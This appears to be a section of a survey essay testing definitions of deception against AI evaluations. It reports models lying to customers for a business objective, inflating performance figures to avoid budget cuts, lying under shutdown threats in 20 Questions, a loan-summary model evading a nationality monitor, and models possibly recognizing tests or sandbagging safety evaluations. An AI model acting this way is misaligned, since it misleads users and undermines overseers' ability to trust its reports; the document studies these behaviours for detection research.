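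Testing for the third marker requires comparing what receivers do after a true message and after a false one. Taylor and Bergen's change in timing isn't enough on its own. They found that many models misreport less once the other player has chosen, which suggests that the models' messages depend on whether someone can still respond, but doesn't show that anyone would believe the messages.

Some researchers infer deception from the presence of an incentive alone. *LH-Deception* (2025) places models in long tasks under pressure, and its auditor looks for a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. Because the pressure makes deception worthwhile, the study treats any deviation related to that pressure as deliberate falsification. But hard tasks also cause honest mistakes. Running the same tasks without the incentive would show how many of the deviations happen anyway.

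Shkolnikov suggests another comparison, based on a simulated trader. A model that has traded on inside information can keep its gains by denying the trade, but a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. If a model favours the first falsehood but not the second, the advantage is probably part of the reason. If it favours both equally, it may simply be bad at reporting what it did. Shkolnikov looks at how strongly the model favours each answer, because a model that strongly favours the truth will still sometimes give the false answer when it picks words at random.

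All these comparisons can miss a habit that training has fixed. Suppose training rewarded confident references because raters liked them, and the model now invents references at the same rate whether or not anyone will rate the answer. The signal no longer varies with its present payoff, so it fails the survey's first marker. Yet the model may have the habit because readers approved of it. Similarly, the daisies with fly-like spots keep their spots when no males are around. A flat rate should therefore leave the verdict open unless the researcher can rule out a benefit from the response. A developer could settle the matter by training two copies of the model, rewarding only one for approval, and comparing their falsehoods.

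Speech that is indifferent to the truth, which Hicks and colleagues call "bullshit", raises a similar difficulty for the survey. Chen and colleagues count its benefits as by-products, but they accept that it can work like deception if false answers reliably engage users and the higher usage influences which models a company deploys. The by-product is then part of the reason the model keeps producing such answers.

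### Letting the receiver respond

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 more recent models with a simulated customer who can believe a claim, challenge it or check it. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, each model acts as a customer-service agent. For example, a shop's rules might entitle a customer to a refund to their card, while the shop would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is owed, without the incentive, and they score only cases where it answers correctly. They then compare a control without the incentive, a version with a private business objective, and a version that tells the model to lie.

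Without the incentive, each of the 16 models with reported control results made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. With the incentive, the average across all 18 models was about 25%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 made no false claims in the scored cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. Some of the false claims were about invented fees or deadlines, not the entitlement the model had shown it knew. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed, the rate for 15 models fell from 21.9% to 14.7%, still well above the control rate.

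Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, 18% of lies to distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. In most cases, a lie succeeded if the customer did not detect it and did not get what they were owed. If we judge each lie separately, only the successful ones meet the benefit clause, as with the capuchins whose rivals left the food. The models did not lie more often to trusting customers, perhaps because they could not easily tell which customers were trusting.

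These results strengthen the case that the false claims are deceptive, because KnownLieBench checks what the model knows, adds an incentive and measures the customer's response. But the company gets the money, so the model benefits only if we count the company's objective as the model's. The customer is another language model with instructions about how trusting to be, so real customers might catch more or fewer of the lies.

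Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, show how much the receiver matters. A model is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver loses the square of the distance between its pick and the true number. The model's loss is calculated the same way, but from a target that is higher than the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

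The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with a bias of zero and four positive biases up to 0.12. With no bias, the models reported the true number exactly. With a positive bias, they typically reported the true number plus roughly the bias, and asking them to be honest made little difference. The size of the falsehood therefore followed the incentive closely, as Chen and colleagues' first marker requires.

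Suppose the true number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, so the model reports 0.62. A receiver who takes the report literally picks 0.62, so the model loses nothing and the receiver loses 0.12² = 0.0144. The report is deceptive because it is false and the receiver's response benefits the model. A receiver who has learned how much the model exaggerates subtracts 0.12 and picks 0.50, so the model loses 0.0144 and the receiver loses nothing.

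Hasani Balyani and colleagues assumed a receiver who knows the models' bias, and concluded that exaggeration gained the models nothing. If a signal's meaning comes from what it correlates with, as with alarm calls, a report of "0.62" isn't false to that receiver, because it reliably goes with a true value of 0.50. The same report can therefore deceive a newcomer and inform an experienced user. A test has to specify which receiver it covers, and most people who ask a sales assistant for advice don't know its bias.

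### Raising the stakes

A LessWrong post, *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, describes a test that varies both the size of the benefit and how much the message can help secure it. The author told GPT-5 that it led a team with a $3 million budget and had to report the team's performance. The true figure was 71.3%. The model could infer that reporting 90% or more would prevent a budget cut or secure an increase, depending on the version of the test.

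The model never inflated the figure when the budget was going to stay the same. It did so in about 28% of runs when it could lose $1 million and in about 64% when it could lose $3 million. Possible gains had a smaller effect, with inflated figures in about 2% of runs for $1 million and 20% for $3 million. The rate was also zero when the whole budget was at risk but nothing suggested that the report would influence the decision, so the threat alone probably did not cause the false reports. Each condition had only 50 runs, so a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

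Claude Sonnet 4.0 sometimes inflated the figure to just below the threshold, for example to 89.6%. If the threshold was firm, that report was false but could not win the money, so it was an error under the functional definition. The author suggests that the model may have thought the threshold was soft and that a lower number would look less suspicious. Naming the benefit in advance doesn't resolve this case, but it prevents a researcher from counting every inflated number as a success.

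In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) threatened a model's existence during a game of 20 Questions. They copied the conversation into parallel branches and checked whether the model denied its chosen object in every branch. No model did so under neutral instructions. Under the threat, the rate rose to 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 26.72% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. A threat changes the tone of the prompt as well as the benefit of lying, so this comparison isolates the effect of the benefit less well than one that changes only a sum of money.

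A further problem is that newer models may recognize when they are being tested. The four models in which Taylor and Bergen's payoff effect survived correction date from 2024 and 2025. The effect did not appear when the budget test was tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the dilemma looked artificial, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The test's author calls both results inconclusive, since the models may have been honest or may have behaved well only because they recognized a test.

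## Cases on which the definition and its rivals disagree

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other definitions of deception that classify the same behaviour differently, so some cases would remain in dispute even with a test that no model could detect.

### Who has to gain or lose

Brian Skyrms's influential 2010 definition starts from probabilities. A message carries information about a state of the world if it changes how probable that state is from the receiver's standpoint. Artiga and Paternotte give Skyrms's measure of the information that a message m carries about a state q:

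I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

P(q) is the probability of the state before the message, and P(q|m) is its probability afterwards. The result is positive if the message makes the state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it leaves its probability unchanged. Skyrms says a message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. He calls sending it deceptive if signalers systematically gain and receivers systematically lose, compared with what each would get if the receiver knew the truth and responded as well as it could.

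Skyrms's leading example is a firefly. *Photuris* females copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male has a 20% chance of being near a *Photinus* female, a 5% chance of being near a *Photuris* female and a 75% chance of being near neither, and that both kinds of female flash. After a flash, the chance that he is near a *Photinus* rises to 80% and the chance that he is near a *Photuris* rises to 20%. Each has quadrupled, so the flash carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about each. If the female is a *Photuris*, the flash has raised the probability of a falsehood, that he is near a *Photinus*, and she gains a meal while he loses his life. Skyrms's definition and Searcy and Nowicki's both count this as deception.

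The flash also raised the probability of the truth, that a *Photuris* is present, from 5% to 20%. Birch points out that this is awkward for the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who require a deceptive signal to make the receiver's probabilities less accurate. They have to deny that the firefly deceives, though biologists treat such mimicry as a core example of deception.

Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception includes white lies, but Skyrms's doesn't, because it requires harm to the receiver. When the coding assistant falsely reported that all tests passed, the user lost nothing because the failing tests turned out to be out of date. The report was therefore deceptive under Searcy and Nowicki's definition but not under Skyrms's. Skyrms thought the harm condition mattered little. According to Birch, he suggested calling deception "strong" when it harms the receiver and "weak"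 when it doesn't.

Artiga and Paternotte want a definition of deception that requires neither harm to the deceived nor benefit to the deceiver. Searcy and Nowicki require only the benefit, so only that half of the argument applies to them. Artiga and Paternotte argue that people tell lies with every combination of gain and loss, including lies that harm the liar a little and help someone else a lot. If those are deception in humans, a definition that covers both humans and other animals shouldn't exclude them. But biologists who can't appeal to intentions have used harm and benefit to separate deception from error, so Artiga and Paternotte need another way to separate them. They use function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On their definition, something is deceptive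 if its function is to misinform and it succeeds.

Artiga and Paternotte's account handles honest mistakes better than the benefit clause does. They count a mistaken alarm call as an error even if it happens to win the caller food, because animals have alarm calls as a result of the times the calls were true.

Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives without benefit to itself, and had to invent their examples. Birch offers a real candidate, the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari. Adults give a "purr" call when they feed nestlings, and by about 14 days old the nestlings associate the call with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food to offer. The fledglings come towards the adult and away from the predator. On Skyrms's definition this isn't deception, because the fledglings benefit. On Searcy and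 Nowicki's definition it can be deception, because they measure benefit by the genes an animal passes on, and the adults are usually relatives of the young they save. The babbler is therefore a counterexample to the benefit clause only if we count the adult's own survival and offspring but not its other relatives.

Birch also finds a problem with Artiga and Paternotte's proposal. An animal might have one call for both hawks and snakes. When it calls because of a hawk, the call also raises the probability of a snake, so it misinforms by Skyrms's measure, even though the animal has no more specific call. If the call's function is to produce this misinformed state in listeners, Artiga and Paternotte have to count it as deceptive. They could avoid this by adopting a stricter account of misinformation, since they deliberately leave the choice of account open. Birch instead requires the signaler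 to exploit a response that receivers have because it benefits them in some *other* situation. Fleeing benefits them whether the danger is a hawk or a snake, so the ambiguous call doesn't meet this requirement.

An invented AI case is a stronger challenge to the benefit clause. A company trains a customer-service model to say, falsely, that customers can't get refunds after a week. It rewards the model for saying this, whatever customers do next. If the training objective is the measure of benefit, no customer's response benefits the model, so under the definition the statement is an error. Artiga and Paternotte would call it deception because the company trained the model to say it in order to misinform, and their verdict on the statement is plainly better. The best defense of the benefit clause is that the company is the real signaler, since it uses the model to send the message and benefits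 when customers give up their refunds.

If nobody planned the falsehood, the two definitions will usually agree about the habit. Training can give a false report the function of misinforming only by rewarding it for misinforming somebody, so somebody's response did bring a benefit. The definition based on function has an advantage when the habit outlasts the reward, because the training history still explains the habit. But applying it requires knowing that history. A developer can look up what training rewarded, while an outside tester usually can't and may have to use present benefit as a clue. Taylor and Bergen treat benefit in a similar way in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), another version of their study. They adopt a functional account, citing the philosopher Vladimir Krstić, and in their working description deception "typically" benefits the deceiver.

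### A bluff that carries no misinformation

Some AI researchers bring intention back in, but define it by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. It applies to structural causal games, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what each depends on. A signaler deceives a receiver about a proposition if:

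1. The signaler intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaler does not believe the proposition.

On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, we ask whether the agent would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

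Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaler knows which. It either defends or retreats. The receiver sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaler is weak. The signaler gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaler's payoffs are therefore:

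| Weak signaler's choice | Receiver does not attack | Receiver attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 3 | 1 |
| Defend | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, the signaler always defends and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaler gets 2 by defending, since nobody attacks, and would get 1 by retreating. If the receiver were never going to attack, the weak signaler would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, so it intends the receiver's decision not to attack. The receiver behaves as though it had seen a strong signaler, and would attack if it saw a weak one, so it falsely believes the signaler is strong. The third condition also holds, because the signaler would defend whatever its type and so, by the behavioural test, has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed it.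 Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the weak signaler deceives.

They don't compare this verdict with the functional definitions, but the comparison is simple. Every type defends, so the receiver learns nothing from seeing a defence. The probability that the signaler is strong stays at 0.9, and log₂(0.9/0.9) = 0. By Skyrms's measure, the defence carries no misinformation and so isn't deceptive.

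Searcy and Nowicki's definition gives no clear answer. On a literal reading, every condition holds, because the receiver's restraint benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if defending meant "I am strong", but the signaler is weak. If the meaning has to come from a correlation, as with alarm calls, defending doesn't mean "I am strong", because weak signalers defend as often as strong ones. If bluffs were rarer, with four in five weak signalers retreating, the remaining bluffers would be deceptive on all three definitions. The probability that a defender is strong would then be 0.9/0.92, or about 98%, and the defence would carry about 0.12 bits of misinformation whenever the defender was weak.

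The receiver in the original game thought the signaler was probably strong before it saw any signal, and would have held back without one. The weak signaler didn't create that belief, but avoided the one move that would have corrected it. This helps explain why bluffing stops being deceptive when everybody does it, strange as that seems. Fallis (2015) similarly argues in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* that a signal doesn't mislead merely because it leaves the receiver less well informed than it could have been. The war game is then closer to withholding than to a false report. Kenton and colleagues' amendment covers withholding, judged by what a cooperative signaler would mention. An enemy has no claim to be told of a weakness, so the amendment doesn't cover this case.

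Explicit claims by language models are easier to judge. If an assistant writes "all tests pass" after every task, the message carries no information by Skyrms's measure, just as the signaler that always defends conveys none. But the sentence has an English meaning whether or not it correlates with anything, so it can still count as false under Searcy and Nowicki's definition. The problem in the war game mainly affects silences and actions, which have no such fixed meaning.

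The formal definition has the practical advantage that a program can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every possible setting of a game and checks whether a policy deceives. When they used it to block deceptive policies in training, agents learned the best honest policy in both games tested. But the program needs the full graph and every payoff, which nobody has for a language model talking to a customer. The researchers also call their own examples simplistic.

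### Stick insects and schemers

A stick insect fools predators because it looks like a twig. A future AI might deliberately underperform in a safety test so that its developers deploy it. For Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a definition that covers both is too broad for their purpose. They want to detect strategic deception, meaning deception that a system chooses because of its expected effect on what someone believes. They adapt Mitchell's levels of deception into three:

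- **Passive deception:** the deceiver can't stop, like the stick insect.
- **Conditioned deception:** a cue sets off an innate or learned response. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before.
- **Complex deception:** the deceiver acts because of what the other party will come to believe, as when a poker player bluffs.

A single performance often isn't enough to tell the last two apart. The dog may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining works. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the behaviour is probably conditioned.

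Smith and colleagues apply the same question to a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The researchers had biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned more reward, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which avoided the penalty and still influenced the decision. It might have planned this or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

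The answer makes no difference under Searcy and Nowicki's definition. Suppose a summary makes a creditworthy applicant look risky. The second copy rejects the loan, which would be appropriate if the applicant were risky, and the rejection earns reward. Either way, the summary is deceptive and the rejected applicant has the same complaint.

People who build deception detectors do need to distinguish reflexes from strategic deception. If they tested a detector on 100 deceptive transcripts, 90 of them reflexes and 10 strategic, it could score 90% while missing every strategic case. This could easily happen, because a reflex and a plan may have little in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues also think that developers don't need a detector for simpler problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and train the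 model to do it less, while a scheming model might work against the measurement.

So the objection succeeds against using functional deception as the only label, but it is much weaker against using it as a first label. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, a proposed taxonomy, groups hallucination, sycophancy and strategic deception together because all of them give people false beliefs, then separates side effects of training from falsehoods that a model selects as a means to an end. Biologists can likewise call the opossum deceptive without claiming that it has a plan. The stick insect may not qualify as deceptive under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which requires a signal. Artiga and Paternotte argue that camouflage isn't a signal, and they consider signal-based definitions too narrow because they exclude it.

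The narrower category is also hard to apply. In one test that Smith and colleagues examine, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene, so they can't say whether it meant to deceive anyone. Under the functional definition, the answer isn't deception, whatever Gemini believed. There is no President, and the researcher who wrote the prompt won't act as though the documents were safe, so no receiver responds in a way that benefits the model.

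### Mistakes that pay

A further complaint is that definitions based on behaviour can't reliably distinguish deception from error. Thormann makes this complaint against two philosophers in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 draft. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This includes misleading truths, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay more tax under a plan that raises everyone's taxes. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, offers a minimal test of whether a system can deceive. As Thormann quotes it, the system must be able to cause false beliefs through behaviour that occurs because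 those beliefs serve its goals. Dung counts something as a goal if attributing it to the system helps predict what the system does.

In Thormann's first case, Mary's phone wrongly shows Tuesday on a Monday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, he mocks her for not knowing the days of the week, and she shows him the phone to make him stop. John now falsely believes that it is Tuesday, which suits Mary, but she has made a mistake and hasn't deceived him. In the second case, a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, although it doesn't. When a user asks whether there is one, the model says yes and links to a forum post, and the user is convinced. Thormann argues that both cases meet Tarsney's definition, and that both meet Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users.

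The benefit clause blocks only part of this argument. Tarsney's definition has no such clause, so any convincing mistake can count as deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki's definition excludes mistakes that don't benefit the signaler. If the model's training rewarded only agreement with a correct answer key, the user's belief brings it no reward, and the seahorse answer is an error rather than deception. But if training rewarded approval and the user approves, the answer is deceptive when benefit is measured by the training objective. Mary also deceives John under this definition, because his response spares her the mockery. Thormann's objection therefore still applies to Searcy and Nowicki's definition when a mistake benefits the signaler, as with the bird that mistakes a branch for a hawk and gets a meal.

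A tester can exclude most of these cases by asking the model about the emoji when it has nothing to gain. The seahorse model would still give the wrong answer, so a test like KnownLieBench would leave it out of the scoring. This is a good fix, but anyone who adopts it grants part of Thormann's point, because it adds a condition that Searcy and Nowicki's definition lacks, about what the signaler knows or at least what it answers in other circumstances.

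Thormann would put the condition into the definition. The draft introduces "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", states that together guide behaviour, whether or not they are real beliefs and desires. A thermostat has very simple ones about the temperature. To deceive strategically, a system must cause a false g-belief in another agent, have the opposite g-belief itself, and act because it has a g-desire for the other agent to be wrong and a g-belief that its action will bring this about. A thermostat can't do this because it has no states about what anyone else believes. The seahorse model doesn't deceive strategically either, because it has the same false g-belief as the user.

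This definition also gives researchers something to look for inside a model, which Searcy and Nowicki's doesn't. Thormann suggests training a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to recognize when another agent is acquiring a false belief. Researchers could check whether the pattern the probe detects is active when the model gives a deceptive answer, then disrupt that pattern. If the model then deceives less well, the pattern was probably helping to produce the deception.

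Deception may be a regularity in behaviour with no single internal cause to find. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can notice the habit, but the program may contain no representation of a discovered attack, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. The Alignment Forum post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that even much better tools for reading a model's internals might not be enough to detect deception, because nobody yet knows how intentions correspond to internal variables.

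Thormann concedes that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception, and neither did Searcy and Nowicki. Thormann also accepts Tarsney's point that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever its internal states. But Thormann replies that a system with the right internal states can fit its falsehoods to each listener, and so is more likely to succeed. Such a system might also behave honestly whenever it suspects a test. The functional definition would still apply to its later falsehoods, but testers would have found no falsehoods during the tests.
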